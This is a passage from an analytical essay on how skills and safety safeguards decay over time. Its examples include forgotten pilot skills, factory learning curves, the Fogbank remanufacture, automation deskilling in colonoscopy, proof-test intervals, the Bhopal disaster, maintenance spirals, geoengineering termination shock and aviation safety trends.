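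The study has no record of how well these pilots navigated ten or twenty years earlier, so it cannot measure how much they had forgotten. Some may never have been good at handling instrument failures. But the pattern matches the 1971 result and both meta-analyses that compared mental and physical tasks, so forgetting is the most likely explanation for at least part of it.

### When a factory forgets

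An organisation can lose skill even if none of its staff forgets anything, because people leave, teams break up, and newcomers do not know what their predecessors knew. Economists have tried to measure this loss in factories, using the hours it takes to build something as a rough measure of the workforce's knowledge.

The best-known model comes from C. Lanier Benkard, who studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner in *Learning and Forgetting* (2000). Factories usually need fewer hours for each aircraft as they build more of them. In the standard account, experience is the total number built so far, so it can only rise. Benkard let it wear away:

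*E*ₜ = *δE*ₜ₋₁ + *q*ₜ₋₁.

Here *E*ₜ is the factory's experience at the start of month *t*, *q*ₜ₋₁ is the number of aircraft it built in the month before, and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, the factory loses no experience. Benkard estimated *δ* at about 0.96, a loss of 4 per cent a month. After a year, 0.96¹², or 61 per cent, of the original experience is left.

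Suppose that a factory has built four aircraft a month for many years. Its experience settles at 100, the level at which the four aircraft it adds each month replace the 4 per cent it forgets. Suppose also that each doubling of experience cuts the labour needed for an aircraft by a third. Then the model gives these results:

| What happens next | Experience | Extra labour per aircraft |
|---|---|---|
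| One aircraft a month for a year | 71 | 22% |
| No production for a year | 61 | 33% |
| No production for two years | 38 | 77% |
| No production for a year, then a year at the old rate | 76 | 17% |

In this model, the factory needs almost three years at its old rate after a one-year stop to get its experience back to 90. A short pause to save money could therefore raise costs for years.

Other economists doubt that factories lose expertise this quickly. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, argue that simpler explanations fit the evidence at least as well. Two of them had worked as economists at McDonnell Douglas, which built the MD-80 airliner. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, they added to the model strikes, parts shortages and the disruption caused when the factory took parts from unfinished aircraft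 to supply airlines with spares. The model then matched the MD-80's costs closely without including any organisational forgetting. When they applied it to Lockheed's L-1011, forgetting mattered much less than earlier work had found, although they had to use a stand-in for Lockheed's parts shortages.

They also looked at costs around strikes, when production workers were away but managers stayed and worked on the line. Costs rose slightly and soon returned to normal. With the assumptions in the table, a three-month stop would raise the labour needed by only about 7 per cent, so a slight rise does not contradict Benkard. The quick recovery is harder to explain with his model. But the people who knew how the factory ran were still there, so a strike is a weak test of what happens when they leave for good.

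Estimates of forgetting have also fallen for another famous case, the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. Researchers had reported rapid forgetting, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used records in the National Archives and found much lower rates, possibly zero.

Forgetting may matter more for quality than for labour costs. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examined 2,732 improvement projects at 295 companies that supplied a car manufacturer, and found that forgetting affected quality gains. Quality bears more directly on safety than cost does, because a factory can keep producing parts at the usual cost while more of them are faulty. Overall, the evidence suggests that organisations do forget, but that 4 per cent a month is probably too high an estimate for a company that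 keeps its experienced people.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Good records should prevent much of this loss, but they cannot fully capture tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together. For example, a beginner can read in a recipe that dough should be kneaded until it feels right, but has to handle a lot of dough to learn what that means.

Drawing on the history of nuclear weapons and on designers' recollections, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that building a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would be uninvented in the limited sense that anyone who wanted them again would have to do something more like reinventing them than copying them.

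The wartime Manhattan Project partly supports this. Its physicists expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi recounted in The Independent that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

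Britain's experience also suggests that missing know-how slows weapons development. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took more than five years to test one, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. But it also had far less money than the Manhattan Project and had lost American help, so missing know-how explains only part of that time. A country starting again would also know from the outset that the weapon works, which is a large advantage over the original designers.

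### Remaking Fogbank

The United States later ran something like an accidental test of this argument with Fogbank, a classified material in some of its nuclear warheads, including the W76 carried on Navy submarines. The government stopped making Fogbank in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it decided to resume production to refurbish the W76. By then the agency responsible had lost almost all of its institutional knowledge about the material, according to a Los Alamos journal account described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*.

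The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, ran into problems producing Fogbank in its 2007 fiscal year, so it began developing a substitute in case it could not solve them. It succeeded in making Fogbank in spring 2008, about eight years after the decision to restart production, and completed the first refurbished W76 that September. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) put the cost overruns at $69 million and the delay at a year or more.

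Lost knowledge was not the only cause. Much of the eight years went into building a new production line, which would have taken time even with the original staff. The Arms Control Association, summarising the auditors' findings, also lists an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor management. The $69 million is therefore a doubtful measure of the cost of lost knowledge, because it includes some of the cost of bad planning and leaves out the basic expense of a new plant.

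The NNSA and its auditors at GAO disagreed about whether the agency had lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank. GAO found that the NNSA had kept few records of the process in the 1980s and that almost everyone who understood production had retired or left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints the NNSA's reply that it "did not lose the recipe". The NNSA said that it had closed the factory and that the retirements had "further complicated" building another. It had an obvious interest in saying this, but it may have been partly right about the recipe.

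According to the Los Alamos account, the laboratory eventually traced the worst problem to a missing impurity. One of the raw materials in the original process had contained a small amount of another substance, which the finished Fogbank needed to work properly. Modern purification removed it. The workers who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told their successors.

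Interviewing staff before they retired could not have captured everything that made the old plant work, because nobody there understood some of it. An organisation can protect itself against this kind of loss by continuing to make small quantities, or by keeping samples of the raw materials and the product to compare with later batches. Both measures cost money every year and are easy to cut.

### Automation and the people who supervise it

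In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automation. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable at it. But they cannot automate all of it, so they leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. That person has to do the hardest part of the job with very little practice at any of it.

She starts with the skill of controlling the process by hand, which fades when operators seldom use it. Operators also need a working knowledge of how the process behaves, which they build by making adjustments and seeing what happens. An operator who takes over in an emergency has to work out what is going on before acting, often in a few minutes. Because something has usually gone wrong with the process, the operator may need more skill than usual.

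Watching an automated system does not keep a person ready either. Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even motivated people cannot pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Casner's pilots reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, against 7 per cent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director.

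Bainbridge also saw that the problem could take a generation to appear. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and can draw on that experience for the rest of their careers, but their successors have only ever watched it run. A company could therefore automate successfully for twenty years and conclude that its operators do not need manual skills, when it has been relying on skills they learned before the automation arrived. Its early record would be a poor guide to how the next operators will cope.

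The same thing could happen wherever beginners learn by doing simple work that a machine can now do. In *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, Rohde (2026) argues that companies which use AI instead of hiring junior programmers will maintain their output while the supply of future experts shrinks. This concern also applies to AI companies that rely on their own models. The argument is plausible, but Rohde offers no new data, and the loss he predicts would take years to measure.

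Bainbridge recommended that operators practice by taking manual control for a short time on each shift, or by training on a realistic simulator if that is impossible. She warned that a simulator can only reproduce failures that somebody has thought of. She concluded that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get so few chances to intervene.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

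Doctors in Poland have provided some of the first clinical evidence on this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious in the camera's picture. Researchers usually judge a doctor's skill by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

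*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the centres did some examinations with the software and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

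Before the AI software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, though the data are compatible with anything from 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If the software caused it, doctors who had got used to AI were missing adenomas in about one patient in 17 when they worked without it.

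The study cannot show that the software was the cause. No centre went without AI for the whole period, so another change that winter could have produced the same result. The centres' workload rose from 795 examinations in the first three months to 1,382 in the second three, including those with AI, and busier doctors may look less carefully. The detection rate with AI was also only 25.3 per cent, lower than the doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Since doctors in many randomised trials find more adenomas with this kind of software, the low rate suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed as well.

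The speed of the decline is another reason for caution. These doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, whereas people in the meta-analysis who did not practise at all took more than six months to lose half of their gain in accuracy. If AI was responsible, it probably changed the doctors' habits more than their abilities. A doctor who has come to expect a box around each growth may search the picture less actively, and that habit might be fairly easy to break.

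A better study would give the software to some centres and not to others, follow them for several years, and regularly test both groups of doctors without it. It should also include trainees. The 19 doctors had learned to find adenomas by themselves, so they resemble the first generation of operators in Bainbridge's argument. She worried more about people who have never worked without the machine.

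### Rebuilding lost skills

People and organisations often recover lost skills. The NNSA said that its new Fogbank was "as good as, if not better than, the original product". Millstone's owner restarted two of its reactors, and the operators whose skills had declined during the shutdown got back into practice. Relearning is usually faster than learning for the first time. *Procedural skill retention and decay* notes that this makes it difficult for researchers to measure forgetting, because people start to improve again during the test.

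Some skills are not worth keeping. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* argues that companies that want to change must often forget knowledge that ties them to the past. A pilot who spends an hour practicing an obsolete procedure has an hour less for one that matters. If a machine does a job better than people and fails safely, losing the human skill may do no harm.

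A skill is obsolete only if no one still relies on it. The FAA has been closing many of the radio beacons that Casner's pilots had trouble using, but it is keeping a reduced network so that aircraft can still navigate if satellite signals fail. This network is a safeguard only if pilots can use it, and if they cannot, it has a latent fault that inspecting the equipment would not reveal.

Simulators and drills can preserve rare skills fairly cheaply. Boet and colleagues (2011) found that anaesthetists who practised an emergency airway procedure in a single simulator session were still better at it a year later. They forgot much more slowly than the averages suggest, perhaps because they were experts adding one procedure to skills they used every day. Drills work less well when they cover only a few familiar events. Seven of the pilots in the 747 study said their regular training at least sometimes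 included dealing with puzzling instruments, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Arthur and colleagues found that people kept far more of a skill when the test resembled the training, although only four of their results came from tests that did not. This suggests that a drill should be about as confusing as a real emergency.

People pass on tacit knowledge by working together, so an organisation has to hire beginners while its experts are still there and give the beginners real work. This is expensive, because for several years it pays two people to do one job. If the organisation waits until an expert resigns, it is probably too late.

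### When recovery comes too late

A lost skill is dangerous when it takes longer to rebuild than the situation allows. Relearning how to make Fogbank took about eight years, but the main result was a late delivery, because the old warheads were still in service. A pilot whose airspeed readings fail may have less than a minute to work out what is wrong, and the 737 MAX was certified on the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. A pilot cannot relearn a lost skill in that time, even if people generally recover lost skills quickly.

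The colonoscopy case falls somewhere in between. A doctor who has become less attentive might recover in a few weeks once someone notices. But a patient with a clear result may not be examined again for years, which gives a missed adenoma time to grow. The doctor's recovery would help future patients more than those whose adenomas the doctor had already missed.

The NNSA discovered its loss of expertise when it tried to make a batch of material and failed, which was costly but safe. Operators who supervise a reliable machine may discover theirs only when the machine breaks down, because nothing before then requires the skill. A regular test without the automation would reveal the problem earlier, just as a proof test reveals a faulty valve.

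Recovery also depends on somebody else still having the knowledge. A hospital that has lost a skill can send its staff to learn it at another, and a factory can hire from a competitor. If a whole profession adopts the same automation at about the same time, all its members could lose the skill together, and the people who remember the old way will retire at about the same time. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) warns that organisations tend to assume human ability will return by itself when they withdraw an AI system. The paper has little direct evidence of what happens after a withdrawal, but the assumption looks unsafe, because people who take the work back have to do it with whatever skill they have left.

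## Why the decline can be sudden

A seized valve or a forgotten procedure does no harm until something else goes wrong, so a plant can lose one safeguard after another without having an accident, even as its risk of disaster grows, perhaps a thousandfold.

### Faults that wait for a test

A relief valve should open if the pressure in a tank gets too high. A valve that has rusted shut looks much like a working one, so the fault stays hidden until a proof test or an emergency reveals it. Engineers rate such a safeguard by its average probability of failure on demand, the chance that it will not work when needed. Dan and Liu (2024) note that international standards recommend this measure.

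Suppose that faults occur at a rate of *λ* a year, and that technicians test the valve every *T* years and repair any fault they find. Right after a test, the chance of a fault is zero. After *t* years it is

1 − exp(−*λt*),

which is close to *λt* while it is small. As NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a Norwegian university text, points out, this chance changes throughout the interval, so engineers usually work with the average. The chance climbs in an almost straight line from zero to *λT*, which makes the average about *λT*/2.

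If *λ* is 0.02, the valve develops a fault about once in 50 years. With a test every year, it fails on 1 per cent of the occasions when the plant needs it. With a test every ten years, the formula gives 10 per cent and the exact figure is 9.4 per cent.

Now suppose that the tank has three such safeguards and that people get hurt only if all three fail. If the faults are independent, the chances multiply:

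| Safeguards tested every ten years instead of every year | Chance that all three fail when needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| One | 1 in 100,000 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000 |

Each of the three cuts may save the same amount of money, but the third adds a hundred times as much risk as the first. An owner who made the first two without trouble would have learned almost nothing about the risk of the third.

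Even the third cut would be hard to notice at a single plant. If an emergency tests the safeguards once a year, accidents there would still be about a thousand years apart on average. The change is much easier to see across an industry of 500 such plants, where the average wait for an accident somewhere falls from 2,000 years to two.

Testing can do harm as well as good, so the best frequency is somewhere between constant testing and none. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list harms that include wear, new defects and equipment that technicians put back incorrectly. The space shuttle's leak check, for example, blew holes in the putty protecting the seals.

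### Why safeguards are rarely independent

The figure of one in a million is too optimistic for most real systems. Technicians often test all the safeguards on the same day, because the plant then has to stop only once. The time since the last test is therefore always the same for all three. The average chance that all three have failed is then *λ*³*T*³/4, twice the product of their separate averages.

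MathPages works through a case like this and shows that the chance of all three safeguards having failed is highest just before each test. With ten-year tests, it reaches about 1 in 170. Spreading the tests evenly through the cycle lowers the average to *λ*³*T*³/12, a third of the same-day figure, without adding tests. *Effects of Proof Testing* (2023), a guide from the 61508 Association, an industry safety group, covers both schedules.

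Common-cause failure usually matters much more than how often safeguards are tested. One technician may set three gauges wrongly in the same way, or one flood may disable three pumps. If 5 per cent of faults disable all three safeguards together, the chance of total failure with yearly tests is about 1 in 2,000, roughly 250 times the risk from separate faults. Adding a fourth identical safeguard would hardly reduce that risk.

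A test that checks only part of the equipment also lets faults accumulate in the rest, however often technicians repeat it. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes a separate term for these "residual" faults.

Common causes of failure also make the rise in risk less steep. In the 5 per cent example, moving from testing every year to every ten years raises the chance of total failure from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 160, a thirteenfold increase. A thousandfold increase is possible only in systems whose safeguards fail independently, which were the safest systems to begin with.

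A budget cut can delay the tests of all the safeguards at once, even if they share no parts. The plant then moves straight from the top row of the table to the bottom. The formula also assumes a constant fault rate, which Dan and Liu question. If old equipment fails more often, putting off tests as a plant ages is worse than the table suggests.

### Bhopal

Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary made pesticides in Bhopal. One ingredient was methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid that reacts strongly with water. On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a storage tank and started a reaction that heated the contents. Gas escaped over the surrounding neighbourhoods and killed thousands of people.

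The plant had several layers of protection. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, the operators were supposed to store as little MIC as possible and keep it cold so that any reaction would be slow. EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* explains that if the pressure still rose too far, a disc would burst and a relief valve would send the gas to a scrubber, a steel vessel where caustic soda would make it harmless. A flare tower could burn escaping gas.

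| Safeguard | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC at about 0°C | Off since June; the tank was at 15 to 20°C |
| Temperature alarm | Warn of heat in the tank | Not working |
| Nitrogen pressure | Keep contaminants out of the tank | Not maintained |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas | Not running beforehand; limited capacity for so large a release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of service for maintenance |

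Much of this evidence comes from Union Carbide itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster* reports that company executives said in March 1985 that the refrigeration unit had been off for five months, against company standards, and that the alarm did not work. The company's investigators also recorded the tank temperature and the state of the flare. *UCC’s Report*, from Bhopal Medical Appeal, a group that campaigns for the survivors, quotes those passages. The details about the scrubber and the nitrogen come from an analysis by BTW Media.

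The test-interval formula only partly describes Bhopal, because several of these faults were not latent. Managers had switched safeguards off or taken them out of service, and a disabled safeguard fails every time. If an owner switches off two of three independent safeguards that each fail 1 per cent of the time, the chance of total failure immediately rises from one in a million to one in a hundred.

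The reasons for the shutdowns are less certain than the condition of the equipment. Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Crime of Union Carbide* says that the plant's management shut down the refrigeration to save money, and turned off the scrubber in October, soon after the unit stopped making MIC. The group strongly opposes the company, so its account of the motives calls for some caution. But the sequence is plausible, because a unit that has stopped production seems to need less protection, even though this one still had about 85 tonnes of MIC in its tanks.

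Staffing had fallen as well. By 1984, six of the original twelve operators still worked with MIC, and the company had halved the number of supervisors. The night shift had no maintenance supervisor. Operators read the instruments every two hours instead of every hour, so a reaction could run twice as long before the next routine check.

Union Carbide also had a recent warning from its West Virginia plant, whose blueprints it had used for Bhopal. On 11 September 1984, managers received a safety survey of the West Virginia MIC unit. According to Bhopal Medical Appeal's *Rethinking Bhopal*, the survey described how leaking cooling water could start a runaway reaction in the storage tank.

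People still dispute how water got into the tank at Bhopal. In 1985 Union Carbide called a deliberate act possible, and it has since blamed a disgruntled worker. The main alternative explanation is that water flowed back into the tank while workers were washing out nearby pipes, because nobody had properly isolated the piping and the nitrogen pressure was too low to keep the water out. BTW Media reports that the Bhopal trial court accepted this explanation, and BTW Media's own analysis found that the public record did not justify a finding of sabotage.

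The company had an obvious interest in blaming a saboteur. Even if it was right, sabotage would explain only how the reaction started, not why the refrigeration was off or the alarm did not work. A plant storing a chemical this dangerous has to expect that water will sometimes reach it by accident.

It is less clear whether working safeguards would have prevented the disaster. The gas might have overwhelmed the scrubber. Refrigeration would probably have helped most, since a colder tank, according to Union Carbide's report, would have slowed the reaction and "considerably extended the time available for corrective action". But a depleted night shift might not have used that time well.

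### How one cut forces the next

The cuts described so far were separate decisions by owners, but neglect can also lead to more neglect. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) found this pattern in more than a dozen case studies of companies. They call the result the capability trap.

In one model, output depends on how many hours people work and how capable the process is. Capability includes well-maintained machines, good procedures and trained staff, and it decays unless people spend time on it. A manager who needs more output can ask for longer hours, but once staff can't work any longer, they skip maintenance and training instead.

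Skipping maintenance raises output at first, because machines keep running when they would have been shut down for servicing, and they start to break down only after a "grace period". When they do, output falls, managers push harder, and staff skip more maintenance.

Managers also tend to draw the wrong conclusion. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a team that needs six more productive hours per person each week. Staff gain two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping improvement work and training. The manager sees all six and concludes that people had been slacking, which overstates the effect of the pressure threefold. When output later drops, the manager applies more pressure.

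Cutting maintenance staff can start a spiral in which breakdowns take mechanics away from the work that prevents them. Suppose a plant has ten mechanics. Four repair breakdowns and six do planned maintenance, which is just enough to keep breakdowns steady. If the owner cuts one post, four mechanics are still needed for repairs, so only five are left for planned maintenance, too few to keep breakdowns from rising.

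Suppose a plant needs six mechanics for planned maintenance but cuts its staff to five, who must also repair breakdowns. If each mechanic missing from planned work leads to enough breakdowns to occupy 1.2 mechanics the following year, the number on planned work falls from five to 3.8, then 2.4, then 0.6, and in the fourth year nobody does any. If each missing mechanic leads to only enough breakdowns to occupy half a mechanic, the number on planned work settles at four. The same cut can therefore lead to a moderate loss or a collapse, depending on whether skipping an hour of maintenance creates less or more than an hour of repairs.

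In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, but that its plants ran for 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Its mechanics were busy with emergency repairs, which cost more than planned ones. Earlier rounds of cost-cutting seem to have caused the problem.

A plant that tries to escape this cycle gets worse results at first, because it has to keep fixing breakdowns while it takes working machines out of service for maintenance. Du Pont built a training game that let staff experience this in a few hours. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at the plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants.

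BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the same game in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months. Later, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four. One team stopped a waste of butane that had cost $1.5 million a year. The repair took two weeks and cost $5,000, and members of the team had known how to do it for eight years.

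These results are encouraging but not conclusive. Repenning and Sterman do not say the plants were chosen at random, and those that adopted the programme may have had better managers. BP announced that it would close the Lima refinery, which gave the remaining staff a strong reason to improve it. Most of the figures are about pumps and costs, so they are better evidence of how maintenance declines than of how often that decline leads to disaster.

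### A tipping point

The capability trap develops over months or years, but *Disaster Dynamics* (Rudolph and Repenning, 2002) models a collapse that takes minutes. It starts from the 1977 Tenerife disaster, in which two airliners collided on a foggy runway and 583 people died. Ordinary problems, including a diverted flight, a narrow runway and garbled radio messages, had built up until the crew of one plane took off without clearance.

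In the model, staff face a steady stream of interruptions that they know how to handle, and any they have not yet handled pile up. Stress is the speed they need divided by their normal speed:

stress = (interruptions waiting ÷ time allowed) ÷ normal rate of handling them.

A little stress makes people work faster. Too much causes mistakes and confusion, and they work more slowly.

The researchers first doubled the flow of interruptions for one minute. The simulated staff sped up, cleared the backlog and returned to normal. The researchers then raised the flow by 120 per cent for one minute, which brought only a tenth more interruptions than the first test. This time the staff sped up briefly and then fell further and further behind, even though the flow had returned to normal.

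The decline can be sudden because there is a tipping point. Staff at first handle interruptions faster than new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks. Past the tipping point, stress has slowed them so much that the backlog grows, which causes more stress. Staff approaching this point may feel confident because working harder has always been enough so far.

The less spare capacity an organisation's staff have, the smaller the burst of interruptions needed to overwhelm them. Cutting staff reduces that capacity, which can make a collapse much more likely even while everyday performance stays the same.

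Chance matters too. In one pair of simulations with the same average flow, doubling the flow's random variation led to a collapse after about an hour. Across many runs at the lowest variation tested, the time to collapse ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes.

The model depends on the assumption that heavy stress slows people down. Rudolph and Repenning take this from the Yerkes-Dodson law, which began with experiments on mice in 1908 and which some psychologists dispute. They argue, plausibly, that the law holds for difficult tasks under severe time pressure. But the figures of 100 and 120 per cent come from a simulation, and a real control room is unlikely to have the same threshold. The model also leaves out problems that staff have never seen.

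It does suggest some defences. One is to reduce the load early, as the crew of an aircraft carrier did one night when several planes with mechanical trouble were waiting to land. They sent the plane with the worst trouble to an airfield on land. That plane ran out of fuel on the way and its crew ejected safely, while the others landed without incident. Another defence is to set firm rules in advance, such as a turnaround time for climbers on Everest, because people near the tipping point can't easily work out new ones.

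The two models may describe successive stages of the same decline. Over years of skipped maintenance, alarms and breakdowns would increase while the number of staff fell, until the problems of a single hour could overwhelm those who remained. This inference fits the staffing cuts at Bhopal, but neither study tested it.

### When the hazard grows behind the safeguard

In these examples, the danger stays about the same while the protection weakens. A lapse is worse if the danger keeps growing while the protection works, as it would with solar geoengineering, a proposed way to cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space.

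In the most studied form of solar geoengineering, aircraft would spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles last a year or two, but carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. If countries kept emitting carbon dioxide while they sprayed, the particles would hide more and more warming. *The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) calls this hidden warming "ecological debt". If the spraying stopped, much of it would arrive within years, an effect known as termination shock.

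*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that termination shock is much less likely than most people assume, because geoengineering would have to be producing a large amount of cooling, stop suddenly, and stay stopped for many months.

One proposed limit on extra warming is 0.2°C per decade. About half of the warming from ending a cooling programme arrives in the first decade, so countries could switch off up to about 0.4°C of cooling at once and stay within that limit. They could phase out a larger programme gradually, taking about 50 years for each degree of cooling.

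A short interruption would do little damage. After a month without spraying, 92 per cent of the particles would still be there, and more than half would remain after eight months. The oceans also warm slowly. Governments would therefore have several months to repair the system or start a replacement.

Parker and Irvine think that several countries could afford to keep backup aircraft. They assume the equipment would cost about $50 billion, plus $12.5 billion a year to run. They estimate that the world economy would have to shrink by more than 90 per cent before the work cost the 20 largest economies over 1 per cent of their combined income. A country that wanted to end the work suddenly would also have to prevent every other capable country from continuing it.

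The political theorist Catriona McKinnon replies that governments often fail to do things they can easily afford, such as cutting emissions. In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, she also warns that countries might split up the system, with one supplying the aircraft and another the particles, so that a failure in either would stop everything. She worries that backup fleets could start an arms race, because whoever held the last working fleet would control the world's temperature.

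*A Fate Worse Than Warming* (2021) raises a similar doubt, noting that governments did not produce enough Covid-19 vaccine even though the benefits far exceeded the costs. It also accepts that only a global calamity, such as a nuclear war, is likely to keep a large programme switched off for years. Rapid warming would be especially harmful at such a time.

Parker and Irvine make a good case that termination shock is technically avoidable. They are less convincing on whether governments would maintain the precautions for a century or more. A backup fleet that never flies is expensive, looks useless and can develop latent faults, so it is the kind of safeguard owners tend to cut. Parker and Irvine themselves mention the floods in New Orleans and the Fukushima nuclear accident as cases where people did not take enough care. But the countries running the programme would suffer from its failure,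 which gives them a stronger reason to maintain it than Northeast Utilities' managers had at Millstone.

Their remedy has a drawback, because if nobody can stop the programme alone, countries that it harms may be unable to stop it. A gradual end also takes longer than some planners allow for. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (2026) calls for systems that operators can phase down over "years to a decade". At Parker and Irvine's cautious rate, a decade of phasing down would remove only 0.2°C of cooling.

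### Two hundred years

A small yearly risk adds up if people have to depend on a safeguard for a long time. Hartzmark and Shue assume a 0.5 per cent chance each year that a geoengineering programme stops for good. The chance that it stops is then 22 per cent within 50 years and about 63 per cent within 200 years (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

The 0.5 per cent is an assumption, and the result also depends on the risk staying constant. If the yearly risk halved every 50 years as people learned, the chance over 200 years would be about 29 per cent. Hartzmark and Shue find that geoengineering still leaves people better off on average in their main scenario, partly because the early decades of cooling prevent so much damage. It can leave them worse off if termination is very likely and does great harm even when there is less carbon in the atmosphere.

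They also rule out restarting the programme, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable. For most safeguards that is too pessimistic, because people can repair a lapse before anything happens. Suppose that a serious lapse begins with a 0.5 per cent chance each year, and that an emergency that needs the safeguard comes about once in 50 years. Harm then requires an emergency during a lapse:

| Time taken to repair a lapse | Chance of harm over 200 years |
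|---|---|
| One month | 0.2% |
| One year | 2% |
| Ten years | About 16% |
| Never repaired | 52% |

The same rate of lapses can therefore be almost harmless or very dangerous, depending on how quickly people repair them. Quick repair requires someone to notice the lapse and still know how to fix it, so latent faults and lost expertise slow repair and move a technology down the table.

### When decline is gradual

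Many declines have no sudden stage. If a technology has only one safeguard, its risk rises roughly in proportion to the time between tests, so ten times the interval means about ten times the risk. The same is true when most of the risk comes from single causes that can disable several safeguards at once. Designs that need no upkeep avoid the problem.

Decline is also gradual where each lapse causes a little harm straight away. A surgical team that stops giving antibiotics on time will have more wound infections within weeks, and the hospital can count them. Frequent, inexpensive machine breakdowns give a similar warning, provided that managers blame the missed maintenance and not the staff.

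Spare capacity and weak feedback also help prevent a total collapse. In the example with ten mechanics, the plant that lost half a unit of work for each missing mechanic settled at a lower level of maintenance instead of losing it all. Maintenance could stay at that level for years, or the owner could hire one mechanic and it would slowly recover.

A gradual decline leaves time to act, but people do not always use it, as New York's slow response to tuberculosis shows.

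## Technologies that became safer with age

Commercial aviation is the clearest evidence that care and safety do not always erode as a hazardous industry ages. Flying has become steadily safer for more than half a century, even though airlines face constant pressure over costs and schedules and most pilots never have a serious accident.

### Fifty years of flying

Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology measured the risk of flying as passenger deaths per boarding, which included deaths from deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study* gives their results:

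| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell about 39-fold, roughly halving every decade. The decline has continued. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) reports that the fatal accident rate for jets was 60 per cent lower in the most recent decade than in the one before. Boeing left out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet settled its cause. Including it would hardly change the rate, because Boeing counted 31 other fatal accidents in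 that decade.

Single years are much less informative. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, counted ten fatal accidents in 2024 and four in 2025, while IATA, which counts a different set of flights, had seven and then eight. Deaths rose in both sets of figures, largely because of the Air India crash. ICAO (2025) also reported that the overall accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024. Someone who looked only at those two years might have concluded that flying was becoming less safe.

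Accident rates could fall even if people flew and maintained aircraft less carefully, because better aircraft could make up for the decline. Better aircraft clearly account for part of the improvement. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) divides jets into four generations. The first had about 2.45 fatal accidents per million flights in the ten years to 1981. In the ten years to 2025, the third had 0.14 and the fourth 0.04. The third generation brought better navigation displays and terrain warnings, and its rate of fatal crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground or water was 87 per cent lower than the second generation's.

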